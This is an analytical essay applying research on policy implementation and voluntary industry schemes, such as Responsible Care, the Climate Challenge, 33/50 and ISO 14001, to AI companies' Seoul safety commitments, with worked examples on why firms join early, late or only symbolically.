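The evidence comes from national staff, so it is a much better guide to what the centre wanted than to what patients received. Many sites had also started their projects before the programme existed, so it is hard to say how much of their work resulted from the freedom it gave them. But the parallel with the Seoul commitments is obvious, since governments let each company design its own framework while hoping that outsiders could compare and check the results.

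A policy can also move within the model. Ellis (2015), in *Personalisation, ambiguity and conflict*, examined a policy of tailoring adult social care in England to the individual. She links the step from forming the policy to carrying it out in local authorities with a shift from symbolic to political implementation. One would expect this shift if officials have to turn a vague ideal into budgets and eligibility rules, because people can then see exactly what they disagree about.

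In the 2000s the British government set performance targets across its departments and monitored them closely. In *The Challenges of Implementing Targets in UK Government*, Boswell and Rodrigues drew on 54 interviews with officials, advisers and ministers to compare how departments treated targets on asylum, defence procurement and carbon emissions. They asked how committed the centre of government was to each target and whether it fitted each department's view of its own problems.

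| | The centre is strongly committed | The centre is weakly committed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy suits the organisation's problems | Consensual implementation | Implementation driven by the organisation itself |
| The policy doesn't suit them | Coercion, or decoupling | No implementation |

The Ministry of Defence adjusted some practices to appear to be meeting its targets, but avoided substantial change. The Home Office, which handled asylum, also began by complying formally without changing its practice to match. The centre responded with much more intrusive monitoring, which forced the Home Office to adjust. By the end of the decade the centre had turned its attention elsewhere, but the Home Office had come to find targets useful and kept using them. The climate department embraced its targets early and increasingly drove the work itself.

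The Home Office case is the most interesting for AI, because the politicians who announced the Seoul commitments had also moved on within a year. On this evidence, a company is likely to keep following its framework if doing so solves a problem for the company, such as reassuring large customers. A company that wrote one only to satisfy governments would have less reason to continue. But the Home Office came to value its targets after a period of coercion that Boswell and Rodrigues describe as damaging, and no government has put Seoul signatories through anything similar.

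Barrett, Osborn and Sausman argue in *Local political actors need the discretion to make sense of and adapt* that local discretion is necessary, whereas the studies above make it look mostly like a problem. They studied a large mental health policy in the UK, which had to fit with each local service's existing procedures, staff, population and overlapping policies. People at each site negotiated a version that met the national specification but differed from every other site's. The researchers compare this to a housing development, where the plan fixes the number, size and quality of the houses while builders use local materials and fit the design to the terrain. They also argue that local experience should be reported back to policymakers, because even a pilot can't show everything that large-scale practice does.

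This is a good argument for leaving the means open, but a weaker one for leaving the goal open, since the builders in the comparison can't decide how many houses to build. Better local fit also doesn't guarantee that patients do better. *Uneven local implementation of federal policy after disaster*, which draws on interviews with 22 officials in 12 municipalities after Hurricane Harvey, gives some support to the distinction between means and goals. It finds that local governments were more likely to implement policies with less ambiguous goals. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covers so few places and clear goals may be more common in simpler policies. Still, an AI pledge could reasonably fix what a company must achieve and let it choose the method, whereas the Seoul text often leaves both to the company.

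### Four AI pledges in the model

The AI pledges contain very different kinds of promises, so a whole pledge doesn't belong in one cell. Four of the promises fit different cells reasonably well.

Protecting unreleased model weights is closest to administrative implementation. The goal is clear, and the company shares it, because a thief would get an extremely expensive product for nothing. Much of the work is ordinary computer security. A pledge to protect weights against a hostile state fits less well. Nobody has settled how much protection would be enough, and such a pledge would involve considerably more conflict because strict controls slow down researchers who need access to the weights.

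Reporting a model's capabilities belongs under political implementation. The basic duty is fairly clear, because an outsider can see whether a report with safety results appeared by the day of release, though the report's quality is open to argument. The duty conflicts with the company's interests because writing the report takes staff time just before a launch, and the results might help rivals or worry customers. This conflict is weaker for flattering results, which also advertise the model. Companies will therefore probably be quicker to publish scores on mathematics and coding than results on weapons.

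Setting risk thresholds is experimental, at least at first. The companies had no agreed method when they signed, and the twelve frameworks that METR compared differed even on whether to use capability thresholds. There is little conflict while a company's models are far below a threshold, because committing to a strict one then has almost no downside for the company. Conflict should increase as models improve, since the people who want to sell the next product have a reason to argue about where to set a threshold that might delay it.

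The promise to halt development is symbolic in Matland's sense because it sets safety against revenue and is ambiguous about when it applies. "Do not develop or deploy" may be the clearest instruction in the Seoul text, but the company decides whether the remaining risk is above its own threshold. If a company replaced that judgement with a definite test result, the promise would become political in Matland's sense. Outsiders could identify a breach much more easily, and the outcome would depend on whether anyone had the power to make the company stop.

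| Pledge | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights (administrative) | Companies with similar resources protect weights about equally well, and the serious shortfalls are at poorer companies | Audits or break-ins show large differences between equally rich companies |
| Reporting capabilities (political) | Companies report promptly when someone they depend on insists, and report late or not at all when nobody does | Punctuality follows a company's wealth and doesn't respond to pressure |
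| Setting thresholds (experimental) | Early frameworks differ in kind, even between companies with similar money and under similar pressure, according to who wrote them and what the company sells | Early frameworks are nearly identical, or differ only with company size |
| Halting development (symbolic) | Whether a company halts depends on how strong the supporters of a halt are inside it, and a change of leadership can change conduct under the same text | Companies with the same wording halt at the same point whoever runs them |

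Scoring companies' published documents can test the predictions about reports and thresholds, but it is a much weaker test of the prediction about model weights, because a company may have good security reasons for not publishing its defences. Testing the prediction about halting requires cases in which a halt would have been expensive. Even the better tests will be rough, because only about twenty companies have signed and the richest also tend to face the most public attention. If rich companies report more, the cause could therefore be either their resources or the pressure on them. Evidence that the same company changes its behaviour when the pressure on it changes would help separate the two explanations.

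### Where the comparison with public agencies fails

Most of this research is about bodies that answer, at least in part, to the government whose policy they carry out. A local authority can delay carrying out a policy, but it can't leave the country's system of government, and it usually depends on central government for money. An AI company isn't subordinate to the governments that asked for its pledge. It can withdraw from the pledge, or ignore it without legal penalty.

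This matters most for the promise to report capabilities, because political implementation depends on somebody having power over the implementer. For a voluntary pledge, that power must come from customers, investors, employees, journalists or the threat of a future law. Reporting should therefore be less consistent than it would be under a similar rule for public agencies, and it could lapse quickly when outside attention fades. In Boswell and Rodrigues's terms, coercion is largely unavailable, so a company that sees no use in a pledge will probably decouple or do nothing. The difference matters less for model weights, which companies want to protect anyway.

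Lipsky's account fits better here because it can apply within the company. A chief executive has authority over the testing team, but the team's working rules can still differ from what the chief executive announced.

An AI company also often knows more than the government about the models a policy is meant to control. Local workers in public services have the same advantage. A teacher, for example, knows her pupils better than the ministry does, but the ministry can set a national examination to check what they have learned. By contrast, an AI company typically builds the model, designs the test, runs it and decides what to publish.

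The gap in knowledge between companies and officials strengthens the argument for discretion in one respect, because officials who don't understand a new model could easily require a useless test. But it also removes much of the feedback that Barrett and colleagues' argument relies on. If a company discovers that its threshold was badly chosen and keeps this to itself, neither governments nor other companies learn from it. We should therefore expect frameworks to vary still, but to improve more slowly than they would if companies shared their results, and an outsider might mistake a convenient threshold for a well-adapted one. The gap also makes capability reports harder to police, because an omitted bad result is much harder to spot than a missing report.

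The last difference is that AI companies compete with one another. A hospital that is slow to adopt a new care model doesn't normally lose its patients to the next town, but an AI company that delays a model to keep a safety pledge may lose customers within weeks. How much business it loses depends on what its rivals do.

Suppose delaying a model's release by two weeks would cost a company $10 million if its main rival also delays and $100 million if the rival goes ahead, and that keeping its word by delaying is worth $30 million in trust from customers and staff. If *p* is the chance that the rival delays, the expected cost of delaying, in millions, is 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*). This is below 30 only if *p* is above about 0.78, so a company that thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to delay will release the model. If both companies face these costs and each thinks the other is 70 percent likely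 to delay, both will release, although each would have preferred that both delay. The same thing happens with other figures whenever going first is valuable enough.

Competition therefore changes the prediction about halting more than any other prediction. Matland's model treats each site's coalition as local, but when one company goes ahead, supporters of a halt lose influence at every rival because their opponents can point to that company. Companies will then probably halt at about the same time or not at all. The same pressure could make their thresholds more alike over time, as they copy the least demanding one that outsiders will accept. It also adds conflict even to protecting model weights, since a well-funded company may still decide that doing so would slow its researchers too much.

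## Why organisations join voluntary schemes early, late or not at all

AI companies choose whether to sign a pledge and, within limits, when to sign it. Signatories may therefore differ from other companies even before they act on the pledge. Research on voluntary schemes in other industries gives four main explanations of who joins and when.

### Four reasons to join

A company may join a voluntary scheme to prevent a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the point that consumers who want a law must spend money organising and campaigning for it. Suppose a pollution law would be worth 50 to consumers and the campaign would cost them 20. If firms voluntarily make cuts worth 31, the law would bring consumers only another 19, which is less than the campaign would cost. The firms avoid the law by making about three-fifths of the cuts it would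 have required. Consumers are also slightly better off, with 31 instead of the 30 they would have had after paying for a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

They also looked at releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. Firms released less when the threat of regulation increased.

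Industries sometimes openly offer voluntary commitments in return for avoiding a tax or regulation. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) describes a promise that Germany's main industry associations made in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level by 2005. In return, the government signalled that it would not bring in an energy tax. But every firm in an industry escapes such a tax, including those that cut nothing, so this motive should be strongest for firms big enough to affect what the government does.

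A second explanation is reputation. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat a voluntary scheme as a club whose members share a reputation that outsiders can't use. Customers who can't inspect a factory can easily check whether it has joined ISO 14001, a widely used standard for environmental management. The shared reputation depends on how the other members behave and how many there are. *Green Clubs* (2010) models the effect of crowding, where membership distinguishes a firm less when most of its rivals also belong. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, found that clubs run by the US Environmental Protection Agency face a related tension between attracting members and upholding standards. Strict standards keep a club small, but membership does little for a firm's reputation if the standards are lax.

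Firms also imitate one another. An organisation gains legitimacy (others accept it as proper and responsible) by doing what similar organisations do. The pressure to join therefore increases as more of them join, because staying out becomes harder to explain even as membership becomes less impressive. This is roughly the opposite of crowding. In 1995, nine months after most members of an American climate programme for electric utilities had signed up, a nonprofit put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined.

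Finally, some firms may join because they already do most of what the scheme requires, so joining costs them little. They may also want credit for that work before a law sets a baseline that ignores it, or want their competitors to bear the same costs. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite scholars who think this last motive was one reason chemical companies created Responsible Care, their industry's safety programme. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, adds that pollution may result from inefficient production, in which case cutting it saves money anyway. But a firm with a poor record has more to gain from a better image, and earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether cleaner or dirtier firms are more likely to volunteer.

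### A worked decision

Suppose full compliance with a scheme costs a firm 10, membership is worth 4 in reputation, and a law on the same subject would cost the firm 60. The gain from joining is 4 plus 60 times the amount by which joining reduces the chance that the law passes.

A large firm whose membership cuts that chance by 15 percentage points gains 4 + 0.15 × 60 = 13. This is more than 10, so it joins. A small firm that cuts the chance by only 2 points gains 4 + 0.02 × 60 = 5.2, so it waits.

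The small firm may still care about the law. If ten small firms all joined, they would cut the chance by 20 percentage points, and each would gain 4 + 12 = 16 at a cost of 10, leaving a net gain of 6. But a firm that stayed out while the other nine joined would gain 0.18 × 60 = 10.8 at no cost. Each firm does better by staying out, so none joins.

Later, most of the large firms have joined, and customers start asking the small firm why it hasn't. Membership is now worth 9 to it in reputation, so the total benefit of joining is 10.2, only 0.2 more than the cost of complying, and it signs. Its opinion of the scheme and the cost of complying are the same as before. If it had already done half of what the scheme required, compliance would have cost 5 and it would have joined on the first day.

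### Signing without complying

So far, a firm that joined had to comply. Now suppose either firm can sign for a cost of 1 and do nothing more. The table shows what each firm has left after costs in two cases. In the first, outsiders can never tell whether a firm complied. In the second, a firm that only signs has an 85 percent chance of being exposed, and it loses the whole gain if it is.

| Firm and value of reputation | Comply | Only sign, compliance unobserved | Only sign, 85% chance of exposure |
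|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.95 |
| Small, 4 | −4.8 | 4.2 | −0.22 |
| Large, 9 | 8 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Small, 9 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 0.53 |

When nobody can observe compliance, signing without complying is always better by 9, the compliance cost that the firm avoids. Both firms then choose symbolic adoption. The small firm no longer has a reason to wait, so the scheme fills up quickly, and a long list of early members is weak evidence of what they are doing.

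Outsiders may eventually notice. If they decide that membership means half as much as they had thought, and this halves both the reputational benefit of 4 and the effect on the law, the large firm's gain falls from 13 to 6.5. Complying then costs the firm more than it gains, while signing without complying still leaves it with a net gain of 5.5. A firm that has been complying therefore has reason to stop, and if it does, the outsiders' suspicion becomes more accurate.

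In the last column, by contrast, the large firm complies from the start because it has more to lose from exposure. The small firm stays out at first, then signs without complying once its absence becomes embarrassing. With these figures, the small firm behaves this way only if the chance of exposure is between about 81 and 88 percent. Below that range it signs at once without complying, and above it the firm eventually complies. So the pattern of sincere early joiners and symbolic late ones needs a fair amount of checking, but not enough to catch every firm that signs without complying.

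Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic explanation of why so many outsiders would accept a signature without looking further. They argued that many formal structures reflect shared rules about what a proper organisation should have, which may have little to do with its work. A hospital might set up a quality committee mainly because respectable hospitals have one, and having it brings the hospital acceptance and resources. If the committee's rules get in the way of treating patients, the staff can keep the committee and carry on working as before.

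This separation is called decoupling. It is more likely to last when goals are vague, inspections are rare and people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith. It can happen without anyone lying. A company's executives could sincerely set up a committee to review dangerous models but never change the launch schedule so that the committee meets before launch. Outsiders who are satisfied that the committee exists have no reason to ask for records of its meetings.

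Even members that comply may put up with those that don't. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that sincere members stay because a public departure could bring down the whole agreement, and they want it to survive more than the other members do.

A company that doesn't change after joining isn't necessarily decoupling its conduct from its policy, though, because it may already have been doing everything in the pledge. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what each company did before it signed.

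### What the studies of timing found

Tolbert and Zucker (1983) studied how American cities took up civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. Most cities had given out public jobs as political favours, and the reform replaced this with formal rules on hiring and dismissal. Cities adopted it quickly where state law required it and much more gradually where they were free to decide.

Among the cities that could choose whether to adopt the reform, early adopters tended to have characteristics that suggested they needed it. These characteristics no longer predicted which cities adopted it later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then a proper city was expected to have the reform, and that the remaining cities were following the others. Staw and Epstein (2000) report the same general pattern in research on other innovations, where practical needs help explain early adoption but predict adoption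 less well over time.

This is fairly indirect evidence of imitation. A city's needs could stop predicting adoption because the cities with the most obvious needs had already acted and the rest didn't differ much. Late adopters could also have waited for a practical reason, to see whether the reform worked elsewhere. City employees, who gained protection from the new rules, may have pushed for them wherever they had enough influence. The result on speed is easier to interpret. Organisations that are free to choose adopt at different times, so we should expect wide differences in when they sign a voluntary pledge, even if every signatory is sincere.

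A better test would look at what organisations adopt as well as when. *Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) did this for over 2,700 American hospitals that could adopt total quality management, a set of methods for steadily improving how an organisation works. Early adopters customised the methods to make their hospitals more efficient, while later adopters took up the standard version and gained legitimacy. Early on, contacts with other hospitals could help a hospital match the methods to its own needs, but later they were more likely to pass on the standard version.

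These two studies suggest that early adopters act on their own needs and late ones respond to pressure. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's study of the Climate Challenge programme, which Virginia Power had not joined, gives a different picture of early joiners. The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry's trade associations set up the programme after President Clinton promised in 1993 to return greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was considering tradable emission credits, which the utilities wanted to avoid. The department acknowledged on its website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

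The programme had much in common with the Seoul commitments. Each utility set its own target and reported its own progress. Utilities faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time. After more than a year of negotiation, utilities signed most of the programme's 124 agreements at a ceremony with Vice President Gore in March 1995, and only 18 came later.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho analysed 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 joined at the ceremony, 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined. They used a statistical model to estimate how a utility's circumstances in one year affected its odds of being an early joiner, a late joiner or a non-member the next year. The table converts some of their estimates into odds, with the other measured factors held constant.

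| Circumstance | Odds of joining early rather than late |
|---|---|
| State's members of Congress score 10 points higher (out of 100) on environmental votes | 1.2 times as high |
| Utility belongs to the main trade association | 2.2 times as high |
| Utility is among the four largest sellers in one of its state's markets | 3.4 times as high |

Early joiners also spent more on dealing with regulators and had invested more in controlling air pollution, so they were under considerable pressure and better prepared. A utility that only wanted to run its plants more efficiently could have done so without signing an agreement with the government, so those that signed at the ceremony probably wanted something from the agreement itself.

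The late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than the early joiners or the utilities that never joined. Political pressure did not significantly distinguish them from non-members. Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that they joined to be associated with greener companies, after the government had declared the programme a success and one more inactive member was unlikely to undermine it. Only the early joiners later cut emissions by significantly more than non-members did.

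The study can't show how far each motive drove a particular utility. It has only 21 late joiners, and some may not have decided independently, because a single agreement could cover several utilities with the same parent company. Some measures can also be interpreted in more than one way. Membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had no significant effect on joining. Delmas and Montes-Sancho take this as a sign that the utilities cared more about legislators than about environmentalists. But Maxwell and colleagues used membership of such groups to measure the threat of legislation, and found an effect.

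### Early and late signatories among AI companies

The Seoul commitments resemble the Climate Challenge more than the hospitals' management methods, because companies signed a text that governments had announced and could have written a framework without signing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written theirs. Signing must have offered them something else, perhaps credit for existing work, influence over later rules or pressure on competitors to do the same.

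| Explanation | Who should sign early | Who should sign late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding or shaping a law | Large developers that governments watch closely and that can affect the rules | Small developers, and those that the governments concerned can't easily regulate |
| Shared reputation | Companies whose customers care about safety but can't check it | Companies whose customers care mainly about price or performance |
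| Imitation and legitimacy | Companies with reasons of their own, whose frameworks should differ | Companies whose peers have mostly signed, whose frameworks should resemble earlier ones |
| Capacity already in place | Companies that already test for severe risks | Companies that first have to hire staff and design tests |

Most of these predictions are the same for the best-known companies. Google is large, governments watch it, its business customers want reassurance, and it already had a framework. Its signing on the first day fits every row of the table, so it isn't evidence for one over another. It is especially hard to tell whether a company joined to avoid a law or because it had the capacity, since the companies with the most to lose from regulation can usually afford the biggest safety teams.

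The reputation and imitation explanations overlap in the same way for late signatories. A company that signs after most of its rivals may be afraid of losing customers, or it may just want to look normal. In the worked decision, either motive would show up as the same rise from 4 to 9.

Signing dates also provide little evidence for choosing between the four explanations, because all twenty Seoul signatories joined on one of two dates, and governments partly determined those dates. A company can only sign when someone offers it a text, so a late signature might mean that a government approached the company late.

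Voluntary commitments also become relevant to companies at different times. Apple could easily have afforded to comply with the White House commitments in 2023, but it joined in July 2024, the month after it announced its own generative AI features. It seems more likely to have joined because it had a product the commitments covered than because it gave in to pressure, although both could be true.

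A company's place in the order can also change from one scheme to the next. IBM, Cohere and Nvidia all joined the White House commitments in the second group, but IBM and Cohere signed at Seoul on the first day, while Nvidia did not sign the Seoul text until February 2025. If joining early or late reflected something lasting about a company, such as its wealth or its attitude to safety, the two orders should match better. Differences between the two texts, and in what each company would have had to do, probably matter as well.

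Evidence other than dates would better distinguish the explanations. If companies sign to avoid a law, their interest should fall when a law becomes less likely. Nvidia and Magic, both American, signed the Seoul commitments after a new president had taken office and federal legislation on AI safety looked less likely than it had in 2023. The prospect of an American law therefore explains their timing poorly, though they may still have had European rules in mind. The approaching summit in Paris and the sixteen companies that had already signed seem more plausible reasons.

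The contents of the frameworks provide another test. If AI companies follow the pattern in the hospital study, early frameworks should fit the companies that wrote them, and later ones should look more like a standard document. A company whose headings and definitions match its competitors', even in parts that hardly apply to its own products, has probably copied them. Similarity alone is weaker evidence, because companies could also have learned which methods work, or competition could have lowered all their standards. Supporting the explanation based on capacity would require knowing what testing a company did before it signed, and outsiders often don't know this.

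The Climate Challenge is also a reason to be careful in judging companies that never sign, since the utilities that stayed out had a better record of investment than those that joined late. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is on neither the White House list nor the Seoul one. Its nationality can't be the whole reason, because other Chinese developers have signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu at the summit and MiniMax and 01.ai in February 2025. DeepSeek may have seen little to fear from the host governments, had no framework to publish, or never received an invitation.

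## Whether voluntary schemes changed conduct in other industries

Comparing members with other firms can't by itself show whether a voluntary scheme reduced pollution, because firms that already polluted less may have been more likely to join. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly by studying environmental schemes in the United States, where a separate law requires many plants to report their toxic emissions.

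### Telling a scheme's effect from a selection effect

Suppose an industry has 100 firms. Fifty have new equipment on order and will cut their emissions by 30 percent over five years. The other fifty have old plants and will cut theirs by 10 percent. A voluntary scheme recruits half the industry and has no effect on any firm's emissions. If 40 of its 50 members have new equipment on order, members cut emissions by 26 percent on average and non-members by 14 percent. The gap of 12 percentage points is entirely a selection effect, but a simple comparison of members with non-members would credit it to the scheme.

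The error can also make a useful scheme look harmful. Suppose the scheme adds 5 percentage points to every member's cut, but 40 of its 50 members have old plants and joined to improve their image. Members then cut by 19 percent and non-members by 26 percent.

| Who joins | True effect | Members' average cut | Non-members' average cut | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly firms with new equipment | 0 | 26% | 14% | +12 |
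| Mostly firms with old plants | +5 | 19% | 26% | −7 |

Researchers have three main remedies. The first, matching, compares each member with a non-member that looked similar before the scheme began. In the lower row, members with new equipment cut emissions by 35 percent and similar non-members by 30, while members with old plants cut them by 15 percent and similar non-members by 10. Both comparisons give the correct effect of 5 percentage points. But researchers can match firms only on what they can observe, which usually includes a firm's size and past emissions but not its plans.

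A before-and-after comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, measures whether the gap between the groups changed when the scheme began. If the firms in the lower row had the same underlying rates in the previous five years, future members cut by 14 percent in that period and the others by 26 percent. After the scheme began, the members' cuts rose to 19 percent while the others' stayed at 26, so the estimated effect is again 5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that nothing else affected only the members at the same time.

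The remaining method uses an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its emissions. If organisers invite half the firms at random, and 60 percent of the invited firms join but only 20 percent of the others do, the invitation raises membership by 40 percentage points. If the invited firms then cut emissions by 23 percent on average and the others by 21 percent, the extra membership produced 2 points of extra cuts. Joining therefore increases a firm's cuts by 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 points. Organisers rarely invite firms at random, so researchers look for circumstances that resemble a lottery, and their results are reliable only if the resemblance is close.

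### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association created Responsible Care and made it compulsory for its members. Its codes listed over 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. Each firm chose its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled none for breaking the codes when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

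King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members in any year from 1990, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

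Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than similar firms at the start. Firms that joined later were much like the earlier members, so King and Lenox found no sign that heavy polluters were rushing to join. But members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. In the firm-level estimates, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

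The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at members' emissions could easily have credited the programme with progress that other firms were making at least as quickly. King and Lenox mention the possibility that the programme drew outside attention to the firms that hadn't joined. If so, it might have reduced those firms' pollution, a benefit that comparing members with non-members would miss.

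The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

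*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. One set of instruments came from a firm's other plants. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join Responsible Care, the owner's plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Another instrument was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

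Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent on average, compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase equals about four years of that decline. The method could still be wrong if plants in the same firm share cleaner technology, because pressure in New Jersey would then directly affect pollution in Louisiana.

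An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives a reason for caution about that figure. It used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Both versions indicate that the programme did not cut pollution substantially, but they don't settle whether it made pollution worse.

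The same paper shows that raw figures can mislead. Between 1990 and 2000, average pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among members and by 2.6 percent among non-members, but the members' apparent advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the plants and firms.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that membership might increase pollution, either because regulators watch members less closely or because firms treat joining as a substitute for reducing emissions. The programme may have helped at the dirtiest plants, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members. But the researchers estimate that it significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

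### What independent certification changed

For its first seven years, Responsible Care had no outside check. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 participating plants to ask nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. The trade association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

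The association then approved independent certification in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. Researchers had an unusually good opportunity to test the effect of certification, because the programme stayed in place while this main feature changed. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) compared accidents at member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. It found that certification had no significant effect on accidents in general, fatal accidents, or accidents involving a breach of the safety codes. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found the same with 1,136 plants.

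Certification may have had little left to improve. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found, according to Li and colleagues, that programme membership significantly reduced work accidents. When Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010, the benefit had disappeared. They suggest that the programme helped only early on, or that non-members had caught up.

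In roughly the same years, one programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. A plausible reason is that an explosion badly harms the firm that has it, while other people bear much of the harm from routine emissions. Managers may also have taken the accident codes more seriously because the industry wrote them after Bhopal. The studies don't test either explanation, but either would mean that a scheme can work for some of its promises and not others.

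Certification may have done more to reduce pollution. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 draft of that study as evidence that members cut pollution by more than non-members once certification began. A draft is weaker evidence than a settled estimate, but the pattern makes sense because an outside check can add the most where a firm would otherwise have little reason to keep its promise.

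### The 33/50 programme and its conflicting results

The US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. It aimed to cut releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33 percent from their 1988 level by 1992, and by 50 percent by 1995, according to Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. Because the baseline was 1988, reductions from before the launch counted toward the goals, though the programme can't have caused them.

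Innes and Sam (2008) quote the agency's description of participation as "enforcement neutral", which meant that firms would face the same scrutiny and enforcement whether or not they joined. By contrast, the certificate from Mexico's Clean Industry Program effectively let a firm delay inspections and possible fines, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011).

In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical firms and adjusted for the fact that members had chosen to join. They found that public recognition and the prospect of avoiding legal costs were strong reasons for joining, and that members cut their toxic releases more than non-members did.

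Later researchers disagreed about whether the programme worked. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also found that members' releases fell faster, but the effect was smaller with participation data for whole firms. Li and colleagues list two more studies that found the programme effective and three that did not. In one of those three, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) weighted the target chemicals by their danger to health and found no reduction attributable to the programme in several key industries.

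A study's result can depend on whether it measures the weight of the chemicals released or the harm they cause. If a plant stops releasing 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent and starts releasing 10 pounds of something a hundred times as harmful per pound, its total falls by 990 pounds but the harm stays the same. The studies also differ in their industries, years and methods, so no single choice explains all the disagreement. Researchers couldn't agree about this programme even though it had numerical targets and public data on every large plant.

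### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 prescribes how a facility should organise its environmental management, and an independent certifier checks that the facility does so. The standard doesn't require any particular level of emissions, and its penalties are weak. In theory, a facility could therefore fairly easily join and then do little.

The American evidence is nevertheless mostly favourable. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed over 3,000 facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjustments for past emissions, past compliance and the decision to join. In a separate analysis of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that joining the scheme also improved facilities' compliance with the law.

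Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* reached a similar conclusion with a sample of thousands of American manufacturing facilities. ISO 14001 attracted companies with better environmental records, and they improved further after adopting it. Responsible Care, by contrast, had attracted dirtier firms. A simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters would therefore have overstated the effect of ISO 14001.

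These results may not hold everywhere. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of Quebec's pulp and paper industry in which plants that joined ISO 14001 increased their pollution relative to plants that didn't join. Studies of eco-certification more broadly, including schemes for socially responsible production, are also less encouraging. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 relevant studies, of which 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Only six of those 14 found a benefit.

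### Which features seem to matter

Voluntary schemes vary too much to be judged as a group. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews the research and describes this variation, and *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Harrison) does not attempt an overall summary of how well such programmes work. *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Morgenstern and Pizer) draws on studies of seven programmes across three continents and concludes that deep cuts in emissions require mandatory rules.

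In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King later identified some conditions for success. Effective schemes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. They also evaluate compliance impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for changing the rules.

The nuclear industry is the clearest example of a voluntary scheme backed by the threat of regulation. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's finding that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute assessed its own members, but a government regulator could intervene. Twice the institute gave an assessment to the regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

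| Scheme | Outside checking | Penalty or threat of law | How researchers measured results | Result |
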